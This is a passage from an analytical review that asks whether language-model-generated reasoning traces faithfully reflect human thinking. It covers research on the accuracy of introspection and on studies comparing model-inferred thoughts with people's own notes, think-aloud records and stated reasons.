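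*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the same bias in mathematics training, where a fixed number of attempts per question favours easy questions. In the example, allowing 90 attempts would recover about 99% of the unusual items. But the kept traces would still tend to give the model's most common reason for a surprising score, while the rater may have noticed something that rarely appears in the model's traces.

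Pooled scores create a separate problem, because there is no single thought process for the trace to match. Zhang and colleagues filtered the HANNA annotations for disagreement, keeping 10,245 of 19,008. This makes the median score more representative of the workers, but it doesn't make their reasons agree. Three workers could all give the genie story a 2, one because they found it incoherent, another because they found it dull, and a third because they were rushing, and no single explanation would be faithful to all of them.

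The model in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* learned to predict proportions, and the same proportion can also result from different ways of thinking. If 71% of people choose a gamble, most may be following one rule and a minority another, or everyone may be wavering but leaning towards the gamble. These two situations call for different explanations.

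### Adding what people said as they chose

If different thought processes can produce the same behaviour, then evidence about the process should change which explanation researchers settle on. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, with 72 people who each made 19 choices between gambles and spoke their reasoning aloud before choosing. A language model then wrote small computer programs, each a possible account of how one person used payments and probabilities to choose. In one condition the model was given only the person's choices, and in the other it was also given what the person had said.

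The researchers kept ten choices per person out of the language model's prompt and used them to score the programs. The score rewarded accurate prediction and penalised extra parameters. Adding the spoken reasoning improved the best program's score for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

Xie and colleagues also sorted the programs into three main families. Some calculated a value for each option and compared the values directly. Others first transformed and combined the gains, losses or probabilities within each option. A third group applied conditional rules. For 69.4% of people, the best program with spoken reasoning belonged to a different family from the best program without it.

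This result fits the underdetermination argument, but the 69.4% is hard to interpret. The search involves chance, so a second search on the choices alone might also have ended in a different family, and Xie and colleagues don't report that comparison. If the search assigned people at random to three equally common families, about two-thirds would change family between searches. The improvement in fit is better evidence that the spoken reasoning contained something useful, but the search used the ten held-out choices to pick its best program, so they were not a completely fresh test.

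The study is also small and covers one task. Xie and colleagues treat the spoken reports as accurate, but a program that fits better with the help of those reports may not describe what happened in the person's head. They conclude that think-aloud data can identify mechanisms "not recoverable from behavior alone". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the search used very few choices from each person, and more choices might have settled some cases without spoken reasoning.

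### When behaviour narrows the possibilities

Defenders of inference from behaviour can fairly reply that a single answer is the weakest evidence they could have. A pupil who writes 52 − 38 = 26 might have guessed, misread a digit or subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. But if the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger throughout a page of thirty subtractions, and gets every other column right, guessing and misreading are no longer plausible. The page can rule them out because the task is narrow, there are many answers, and the problems vary enough for the explanations to predict different results.

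Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, show how to check whether an experiment can distinguish between the processes that might have produced people's choices. They simulated five models of learning which of two slot machines pays out more often, with 1,000 choices per simulation, and tested whether a standard comparison picked out the model that had generated the data. The five were much easier to tell apart when the choices had little randomness, but with more randomness the comparison identified the most complex model only 30% of the time. Wilson and Collins add that a comparison can only rank the models that researchers thought to include.

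Some mathematical results are more optimistic. Suppose people fall into a few hidden types and each person answers several questions, with the answers independent of one another within a type. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) analyses when the answers reveal how common each type is and how its members tend to respond. Three questions can generally be enough, provided the types differ sufficiently in how they answer. But the types are unlabelled, so even if the calculation could separate two groups of story raters, a researcher would still have to work out that one dislikes incoherence and the other dislikes dull subjects.

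Varied situations help in a similar way when researchers infer what someone wants from what they do. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify an agent's goals, if the researcher already knows how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the researcher doesn't know this, even perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour isn't enough. A shopper who always buys the cheapest jacket may want to save money and be good at it, or want to waste money and be consistently bad at it. They argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, which is about as simple as the first.

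People dismiss the second explanation because they share assumptions about how others think. A language model may have learned many of these assumptions from human writing, and they may often be right. But they do not come from the data, so a matching answer does not confirm them.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* includes a control experiment in which the true decision process was known, because the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a rule that always picks the option with the higher average value. After training on 13,102 varied problems, the model's traces focused on calculating and comparing average values, as they should have, but some still mentioned risk aversion, which had no part in the rule. The researchers suspect that this happened because the prompt still implied that people had made the choices. In the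 main experiment, which used human choices, versions of the model that wrote no reasoning predicted about equally well, so accurate prediction was not evidence that the written reasoning matched people's thinking.

Researchers can also test one explanation against many tasks. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) fits a single interpretable model to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. The review *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that such breadth makes an accidental fit less likely, but that matching behaviour does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it.

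Answers therefore narrow down the thinking behind them well when each person gives many fairly consistent answers, rival explanations predict different answers to the items, and at least one of those explanations is close to the truth. Story rating with inferred traces meets few of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues' filter treats each story separately, so it doesn't use a worker's other ratings. Many ratings from one worker, on stories that varied in coherence and subject, could show that this worker usually penalises dull subjects more than broken plots, but the worker could still have given the genie story a 2 for some other reason.

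## How accurately people report their own thinking

The obvious way to find out why a worker gave the genie story a 2 is to ask them, and any check of a generated trace against a particular person depends on such self-reports. Psychologists have tested how accurate self-reports are by setting up situations in which they knew, or could estimate, what had influenced people, then asking those people what had influenced them. Accuracy ranged from almost none to very high, depending on the task, the question and when it was asked.

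### Reasons that anyone could have guessed

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

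In another experiment, closer to story rating, researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Average ratings of the extract's emotional impact with and without the passage differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the passage said it increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would.

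Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain why they did something, they use theories that most of their culture shares to consider what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Their explanations are correct when the real cause is also a plausible one.

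If that is right, an outsider should be able to give the same answers. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this by asking women to read a file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers found each detail's actual effect by comparing ratings from women who had read different versions of the file. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the details.

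| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders guessed just as accurately, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting an accurate report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

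These correlations call for some caution because each one compares averages for only five details, and a group average can't show whether any one participant knew her own reasons. A later reanalysis of the same experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson do not claim that people can never be accurate, and they say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also say that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

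Still, the figures for liking show how a test of inferred traces could go wrong. Outsiders and participants largely agreed on reasons that had little to do with the ratings. A language model that has learned the same common theories could agree with the participants too, and a researcher who scored its traces against the participants' explanations would mistake that agreement for accuracy.

People may be especially prone to such errors when a form asks them for several scores. In another experiment, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found the accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found it attractive. The students who disliked the teacher said the accent had made them like the teacher less, when in fact their dislike had made the accent irritating. Similarly, a bored HANNA worker might give a story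 a low coherence score because of the boredom, and then sincerely blame the boredom on incoherence.

### What people can report while they think

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that such failures come from asking people for information they never had. In their account, people can report what they are attending to, which short-term memory holds for a few seconds, perhaps four items at a time. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 can say "315" on reaching that intermediate product, but someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to report because the 7 comes straight from long-term memory.

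Ericsson and Simon most trust reports from people who say whatever is on their mind during a task, without selecting or explaining it. A report given immediately after a short task can also be reliable, because much of the information is still in memory. Reports become less reliable after a delay, or when one question covers many trials. They are also unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, because people then work out an answer instead of remembering one. Questions about motives and reasons are often of this kind.

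On this view, the stocking survey could hardly have produced accurate answers, because a shopper who never noticed the position of the stockings had no memory of it to report. The students who predicted their reaction to a passage they hadn't read could not have relied on memory either. Ericsson and Simon accept these results but reject the conclusion that reports about thinking are generally worthless.

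Evidence for the accuracy of concurrent reports, which people give while doing a task, includes a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card. Their placements matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, although the rules may have left out something else that people noticed.

Ericsson and Simon expect such omissions. People don't report steps that practice has made automatic, and they tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding. A think-aloud protocol is therefore better evidence that a person considered something than that they didn't. If a generated trace mentions a story's imagery and the rater's protocol does not, the trace isn't necessarily wrong.

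The wording of the question also matters. Someone who mentions a subgoal unprompted gives better evidence of having used it than someone who says yes when asked about it. Ericsson and Simon warn that a fixed list of answers can push people into guessing, and that their replies won't show they guessed. This is a problem for Zhang and colleagues' proposal that raters pick the generated trace closest to their own reasoning. A rater who chose a score on instinct might easily accept a fluent paragraph about incoherence as what they had thought.

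### Whether talking changes the thinking

Even an accurate think-aloud record would be a poor standard if speaking changed how people thought. Ericsson and Simon review an experiment in which people had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In a study of mental multiplication, speaking made no reliable difference even to speed.

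Asking people for reasons had a larger effect. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between pegs, people who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up experiment, people who stated their reasons silently showed a similar reduction in moves, so the benefit seems to come from looking for reasons rather than from speaking. This improvement is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how people normally think, because the record describes a more deliberate process than the usual one.

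Later experiments also found that simply thinking aloud, which had been considered harmless, can impair people's ability to recognize faces and solve insight problems, in which the answer seems to arrive suddenly.

Looking for reasons can make a rating less informative in matters of taste. Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to write down why they liked or disliked some puzzles before rating them. These ratings matched how long people played with each puzzle less closely than ratings given without written reasons. A "why?" box on the HANNA form might therefore have changed the scores as well as explained them, especially if workers had to fill it in first.

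### Explaining a choice they did not make

People can give false explanations for a choice even seconds after making it. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead.

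Most people failed to notice the swap, and many then explained a choice they hadn't made. For example, a man who had pointed to a dark-haired woman but was handed a photograph of a blonde might say that he preferred blondes. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". In a later experiment, shoppers explained why they preferred one jam while tasting the one they had rejected.

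These explanations cannot describe how the participants reached their choice, because they explain a different choice. The participants were in much the same position as a model that has to explain a score it has already seen. They had an object and an apparent decision, and they found something about the object that would explain the decision.

The experiment shows that a sincere and specific explanation can be a rationalisation. It doesn't prove that people invent their explanations of genuine choices, because a preference between two strangers' faces may be weak and people have little reason to suspect a trick.

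### Estimating what mattered from a hundred choices

People did much better in a more recent test of self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first three, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

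Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as deciding based on only one attribute.

The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices themselves. In the standard model, the value of an option is

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is how well the option does on one attribute, and each w is how much that attribute matters to the person. If someone repeatedly gives up a better kitchen for more space, the fitted weight will be higher for space than for the kitchen. Morris and colleagues also fitted versions of the model that use the shortcuts, and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they may have counted some accurate reports as wrong.

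For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The table gives the average correlations and the share of people who correctly reported their whole method, meaning which shortcuts they had and hadn't used.

| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
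| Correlation, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correlation, each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Whole method reported correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Excluding these participants lowered the average correlation only slightly. People were less accurate in reporting their method, but their accuracy was still far above the 17% expected by chance.

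These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80.

Participants' reports were also more accurate than Ericsson and Simon's account would suggest for general questions asked after 100 trials. The design may have helped, since the options appeared as tables of attributes and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that are less explicit. HANNA workers scored stories, which don't come with a list of attributes, and had no reason to monitor how they arrived at a score.

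The fitted weights are estimates, and fitting them assumes that a person chose in the same way throughout. Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the models would mostly add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than measured. But the weights summarise 100 choices, while inferred traces usually concern one judgement. Someone may know that they generally care most about size and still be wrong about why they picked a particular home.

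### The outsider's position

In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues applied Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test to the same choices. Each of 421 new participants saw all of one earlier participant's choices and estimated that person's weights and method. These observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices did not.

The choosers were still more accurate. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. Observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than others, which counts against the idea that choosers only knew what people like them tend to want. But the choosers could have relied on private memories of similar decisions, and Morris and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the advantage comes from introspection.

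Like the observers, a model that writes an inferred trace has the item, the person's answer and general knowledge about people, but no memory of making the judgement. It often has less information than these observers did. They saw 100 choices by the same person, while the model that wrote the genie trace had a single story and a pooled score. A model might still use the same information better than a paid volunteer, so the observers' accuracy is a baseline that it could exceed.

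To interpret agreement between traces and self-reports, researchers need to know how often outsiders' guesses match the same self-reports. Suppose a model's traces match raters' explanations of their story scores 60% of the time. If other people who see only the story and the score also match them 60% of the time, the traces may reflect only common knowledge about why people dislike stories. A higher figure for the model would suggest that its traces capture the raters' thinking only if the raters' explanations are themselves more accurate than outsiders' guesses. Otherwise, the model could just be better at predicting what people say about themselves.

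### Spoken reasoning and the choices that followed

Records of people thinking aloud used to be too expensive to collect and analyse in large numbers. In *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025) assembled 44,038 transcripts of people reasoning about gambles, each paired with the choice the person made. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. The approach also worked across individuals with only a few examples. The researchers conclude that what people say contains information their behaviour alone doesn't provide.

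In an earlier experiment, the same three researchers asked 72 students to think aloud before choosing between two gambles (Xie, Xiong and Wilson, 2024, *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*). GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices correctly when it had the transcripts, but only 51.1%, about the same as guessing, when it had just the description of the gambles.

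Some of that improvement may arise because people who speak just before choosing sometimes say which option they are about to take, so the model can predict the choice from that statement alone. The researchers don't report removing such statements in the 2024 experiment, and the same problem could affect the larger dataset. Speech may still reveal more than the choice, since adding it also changed the kind of cognitive model that Xie and colleagues found for most participants. But accurate prediction from a transcript shows mainly that people's words and actions agree. A stocking shopper who praised the knit of the right-hand pair and then chose it would be just as predictable, even if the pair's position had influenced the choice.

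In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had people write an explanation for each choice they made between gambles. A language model then identified which reasons from a prepared list appeared in each explanation. According to TU Dresden's *New TUD study* (2026), the list included focusing on the best possible outcome and avoiding a big loss. The reasons were consistent with the choice on 95% of trials, but a reason made up to fit the choice would also be consistent with it.

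More encouragingly, the typical reasons for each problem predicted new choices about as well as established computational models did. Fuławka and colleagues also found that the reasons depended more on the problem than on the person, so an outsider who knows the gamble should often be able to guess the reason. Gambles are therefore a relatively easy task for inferred traces and a weak test of whether a trace captures something about an individual.

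### Which reports can serve as a standard

For tasks that people solve in conscious steps, such as arithmetic, puzzles and choices between simple gambles, a think-aloud protocol is the best standard available. Researchers can use it to check whether a trace contains the considerations the person mentioned, and in what order. They should be more cautious about penalising a trace for considerations the person didn't mention. Coding the protocols introduces further error. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated coding method for a number puzzle that agreed only moderately with human coders.

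When people choose repeatedly between options with clearly stated attributes, their later reports of what mattered to them are a reasonable standard for judging a trace. These reports describe a person's general priorities, so researchers can use them to test whether a trace gives the right weight to price or size, but not whether it explains a particular purchase.

A written reason for a single judgement of taste, such as an engagement score, is much weaker evidence of how the rater reached that judgement. It shows how the rater justifies the score. To treat it as the cause, we would need separate evidence that the feature the rater named affects their scores.

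Even where people's reports of their own thinking are a good standard, researchers should not expect an accurate trace to match them perfectly. A trace that gave exactly the weights fitted to a person's choices would correlate with the person's own report only as closely as those weights do, which on average is 0.80 or 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. A trace that reached 0.90 against the film reports would be reproducing people's mistakes about themselves along with what they got right, so it would be no more faithful than one that reached 0.57.

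High agreement can also hide a large error. If a trace's weights have a correlation of a with a person's report, and the report has a correlation of b with the weights that actually drove the choices, the correlation between the trace and the actual weights can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.8, the lowest possible value is 0.28. If a stays at 0.8 and b falls to 0.57, the average for films, the lowest possible value is about −0.04. In that case, a trace could agree closely with what someone said about their choices and still be unrelated to what produced those choices.

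## Generated traces compared with recorded human thoughts

Several recent studies compare generated text with what people said or wrote about their own thinking at the time. The generated text usually overlaps with the human record but misses much of it, and tends to be tidier and more generic. It is hard to say how serious these differences are, because people's accounts of the same task also differ from one another, and few of the studies measured how much.

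### Guessing why someone sent a message

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and had each person chat with one of 20 language models. Participants chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes for each. As they chatted, they could write notes, which the chatbot could not see, on their reasons for sending each message and their reactions to each reply. They wrote 10,174 notes across 17,058 messages.

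The notes are self-reports, and Jin and colleagues don't treat them as a record of participants' thoughts as they occurred. Participants also learned in the tutorial that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes, which may have encouraged them to give neater reasons than they had.

Jin and colleagues then asked three leading models of the time to infer the notes. To infer a reason, a model received the conversation up to and including the user's message. This is close to writing an inferred trace, since the model's input included what the person had done and its task was to explain why. To infer a reaction, it received the conversation up to the chatbot's reply and, where there was one, the user's next message. A different model graded each guess from 1 to 5 on how closely its meaning matched the user's note. A 2 meant minimal overlap, and a 3 meant the guess captured part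 of the thought but not its core.

The table also shows a second test, in which the same models predicted the user's next message with and without the real notes.

| Model | Inferring reasons (1 to 5) | Inferring reactions (1 to 5) | Next message, conversation only (0 to 100) | Next message, with real thoughts (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 | 22.1 | 28.9 |
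| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 | 21.6 | 30.6 |

In one of the failures, a learner asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, then wrote, "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 guessed that the learner wanted to know whether the licence test covered the switches. The learner's own note mentioned "legal reasons, to avoid being flagged or arrested" and the danger of learning alone. The guess was wrong about what the learner was thinking, although it was plausible and nothing in the conversation ruled it out.

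In a less clear-cut failure, a user asked for a quick meal before the gym, received a recipe that involved a microwave, and replied that they didn't have one. GPT-5.4 guessed that the user liked the idea but was partly dissatisfied because of the microwave. In their note, the user only praised the detailed answer, so the guess scored 1. Jin and colleagues say that the model invented the complaint. But the user did ask for other suggestions, so they may well have noticed the problem and left it out of the note. Such notes, like think-aloud protocols, can omit things the person considered.

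### What a score of 2.93 can be compared with

Jin and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty inferring thoughts. However, they did not have strangers guess the notes too, as in Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test, so the low scores may reflect how little a conversation reveals rather than a weakness in the models. Even the user who wrote a note might not score 5 by writing the same reason again from memory.

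Some of their other results allow a rough comparison. On a very similar five-point scale, GPT-5.4 graded how much of each reason was apparent from the user's message, and the average was 3.22. Repeating the message might therefore have matched the reason about as well as the models' guesses did, although the graders and the wording of the scale were not identical. For reactions, the user's next message scored 2.00 and the models' guesses scored 2.54, so the guesses probably added something.

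A simple baseline would have been useful for reactions too. Jin and colleagues classified 72.2% of the reactions as plain approval, so a program that always guessed "I'm happy with this answer" would have been right about the user's general attitude most of the time. It might still have scored poorly on the details, but without that comparison we can't tell how much the models gained from reading the conversation.

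### What the real thoughts added

Access to the real notes raised the average score for predicting the next message from 21.6 to 30.6. In one conversation, a chatbot kept answering an anxious user with further questions, and the user noted, "It always ask me questions". The user's next message was "Why do you always ask me questions instead of giving me solutions?" GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted a complaint when they had the note, but without it they predicted that the user would answer the chatbot's latest question.

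Real thoughts can also make predictions worse. A user who wanted to learn the piano noted that a reply had too many bullet points, but didn't mention the formatting in the next message. All three models predicted that message less well with the note than without it. People act on only some of their thoughts, so even a trace that is faithful to the person can have this effect.

The average gain applies only to the notes Jin and colleagues kept, which a model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for how much they revealed beyond the conversation. A typical note would probably help less. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after the ten minutes were up, so they may have written some reactions to a reply after they had already answered it. Timestamps on the notes would make it possible to check this, but Jin and colleagues describe selecting notes only for quality.

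They also did not test whether generated thoughts would have worked as well. That would have required a third condition, in which each model wrote down its own guess at the user's thoughts before predicting the message. Such guesses contain no information from outside the conversation, but writing them out might help a model use the information already in it. If they had produced the same nine-point gain, the real notes would have been unnecessary for predicting the message. The low scores for inferring thoughts make an equal gain unlikely, but don't rule it out.

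Real reasons made much less difference in online shopping. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) collected shoppers' reasons through a pop-up that had an 8% chance of appearing after certain actions. Four models then predicted each shopper's next action, with and without the reasons given earlier in the session. The reasons raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for two models and lowered it by less than one for the other two. The effect was probably small because there were so few reasons. The version of the data used for the test had 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, so most predictions had no recent reason to draw on. The main results cover only the predicted actions, so they do not show whether a model could have written the shoppers' reasons.

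### Students who think aloud

Speech recorded during a task is closer to the thinking itself than a typed note, which is already a considered statement. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether a model could continue such speech. They used recordings of ten students at US universities who spoke their thoughts while using tutoring software to solve problems about quantities in chemical reactions. The software gave hints and marked each step, and the recordings contain 630 utterances, each followed by a marked step.

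The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next thing the student would say. In the simple condition, the model received only the student's previous utterance. In the extended condition, it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries, the part of the screen the student was using and the software's feedback.

To compare each continuation with what the student really said next, Borchers and colleagues used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

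cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The average was 0.16 in the simple condition and 0.19 in the extended one.

The examples show the difference. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model's continuation began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and reconstructed the whole problem with formulas. After "Let's get the second hint", it explained the entire route to the answer, which a student asking for a hint would be unlikely to do.

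Borchers and colleagues also found that the model's continuations were more similar to the preceding context than the students' own were. The model's similarity scores were 0.22 higher in the simple condition and 0.44 higher in the extended one. The extra context made the model's text slightly more like the students', but it also doubled this gap in coherence.

Part of the larger gap may come from how coherence was measured. The extended context included the text of the problem, so a continuation that repeated its terms would score as coherent. A student looking at the problem on a screen can mutter "divide that by six" without saying "glucose" or "moles", so the students' thinking may have been more connected than their words.

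### Overestimating the students

Borchers and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 how likely the student was to get the next step right. Students got about 36% of steps right, but the model's estimates averaged 69% in the simple condition and 83% in the extended one. When it had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success on 42% and 56% of steps, respectively, so the size of the error depended heavily on how the question was asked.

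The model was also poor at predicting which steps students would get wrong. Given one step a student got right and one a student got wrong, it gave the correct step the higher probability 53% of the time in the simple condition and 57% in the extended one, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2, also overestimated the students' performance. A tutoring system that relied on such estimates would tend to withdraw help too early.

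Borchers and colleagues offer three explanations for the unrealistic think-alouds. First, models do not have the limited working memory and attention that make people pause and leave sentences unfinished when a problem gets hard. Second, models only reproduce the language of emotion, without feeling the frustration and self-doubt that affect what people try next. Third, models do not learn during a problem the way students do, sometimes through a sudden insight. The researchers add that models are trained mostly on polished solutions written by experts.

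All of these are reasonable, but the experiment did not vary any of them. A model also doesn't need a limited memory to write short fragments, since it could learn to imitate them. A simpler explanation for some of the result is that the prompt included little about how novices talk. Borchers and colleagues kept it minimal because they wanted to know how a model behaves by default in tutoring products. Their result is good evidence about that default behavior, but weak evidence about what a model could do with a description of novice speech or a few real examples.

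The similarity scores also lack a human baseline. Nobody could reliably predict a student's next words from "Two atoms". The recordings would have allowed a comparison between different students working on the same step. If two students' utterances had a similarity of only 0.25, a score of 0.19 would look quite good.

### Reasons for a click

Product testing provides one such baseline, with many more people. In a first-click test, participants see an image of a web page or app and choose where they would click to complete a task. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) obtained twelve such tests that organisations had run for their own purposes. Together the tests had 3,431 participants and 45 open-ended questions, many of which asked people to explain their choices. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same images and questions, along with a description of the participants,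 and had it generate answers for the whole group. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that runs a user-research platform, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

In 71% of tasks, GPT-4.1 and the participants most often clicked the same element. Its explanations were less convincing. Participants described options they had considered and rejected, information they had overlooked, or how an earlier task had shown them where to look. The generated answers mostly named a feature and praised it. When a task mentioned a family making plans, some called the page "family-friendly", though the page had nothing to do with families and no participant had described it that way.

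Some generated answers could not have been true of any participant, such as complaints about slow loading when the participants had only looked at a still image. Researchers can detect errors like this one, and like the remark about "the user" in the genie story trace, without knowing what any particular person thought.

### What similarity scores measure

Kuric and colleagues used the same embedding model as Borchers and colleagues and reported a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the chemistry students. The two results are much closer than they look because the studies compared different things. Borchers and colleagues compared individual utterances, whereas Kuric and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the human answers to each question, did the same for the generated answers, and compared the two averages.

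Averaging removes most of what makes each answer individual and leaves what the answers have in common, such as the topic. Suppose that every vector has length 1, that two people's answers have an average similarity of h, that two generated answers have an average similarity of m, and that a human and a generated answer have an average similarity of c. For large groups, the similarity between the averages is then

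c / √(h × m)

The variation in answers that Kuric and colleagues report implies that h was about 0.24 and m about 0.30. With a similarity of 0.70 between the averages, c comes to about 0.19. This estimate is rough because their figures are averages over many questions, but it suggests that individual generated answers were about as close to human ones in product testing as in chemistry. It also suggests that two people's answers to the same question were not much closer to each other, at 0.24.

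*EVADE* (2025) reports a difference in the same direction on the task that Hong and colleagues studied, judging whether a statement follows from a text. When people and models explained the same answers, a model's explanation was consistently less similar to a person's than two people's explanations were to each other.

Embedding scores have other weaknesses that a human baseline doesn't remove. They mix content with style, so a two-word remark and a long paragraph can get a low score even if they express the same idea. They can also give a high score to opposite reasons that share a topic, such as "I chose it because it was cheap" and "I didn't care that it was cheap". A bland answer close to the human average also tends to score well against everyone's thoughts, even if it doesn't describe any one person's thinking.

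A language model used as a grader can recognise a paraphrase or a contradiction, but it must also judge which differences matter. One ThoughtTrace participant, who was working on a timetable with the chatbot, told it that people at home kept interrupting with requests for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the participant wanted advice on handling the interruptions. In their note, the participant wrote that they felt close to a solution and had remembered another big problem. The guess scored 1, the grade for no meaningful overlap. But the guess and the note could both be true, since the guess is about what the participant wanted and the note is about why they raised the subject at that point. Grading against a single note can therefore give a low score to a true reason because the participant recorded a different one.

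### Moral judgements with the same verdict

Having people and models choose their reasons from the same fixed list avoids some of these difficulties. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people and seven models judged each of 500 short moral scenarios from an existing test set. For three of the five types of scenario, they also chose their reasons from a list.

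The three strongest models gave the same verdict as the majority of people on 88% to 89% of scenarios. The table shows how closely their reasons matched. In the first two rows, annotators could choose several moral principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, and the score for each pair of annotators is the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. In the last two rows, annotators chose one option, and the score is the share of pairs that chose the same one.

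| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why a claim to fair treatment succeeds or fails | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The models' agreement with people is between 83% and 89% of people's agreement with each other, shown in the first column. Without that baseline, a score of 0.350 would suggest that the models had largely missed people's reasons.

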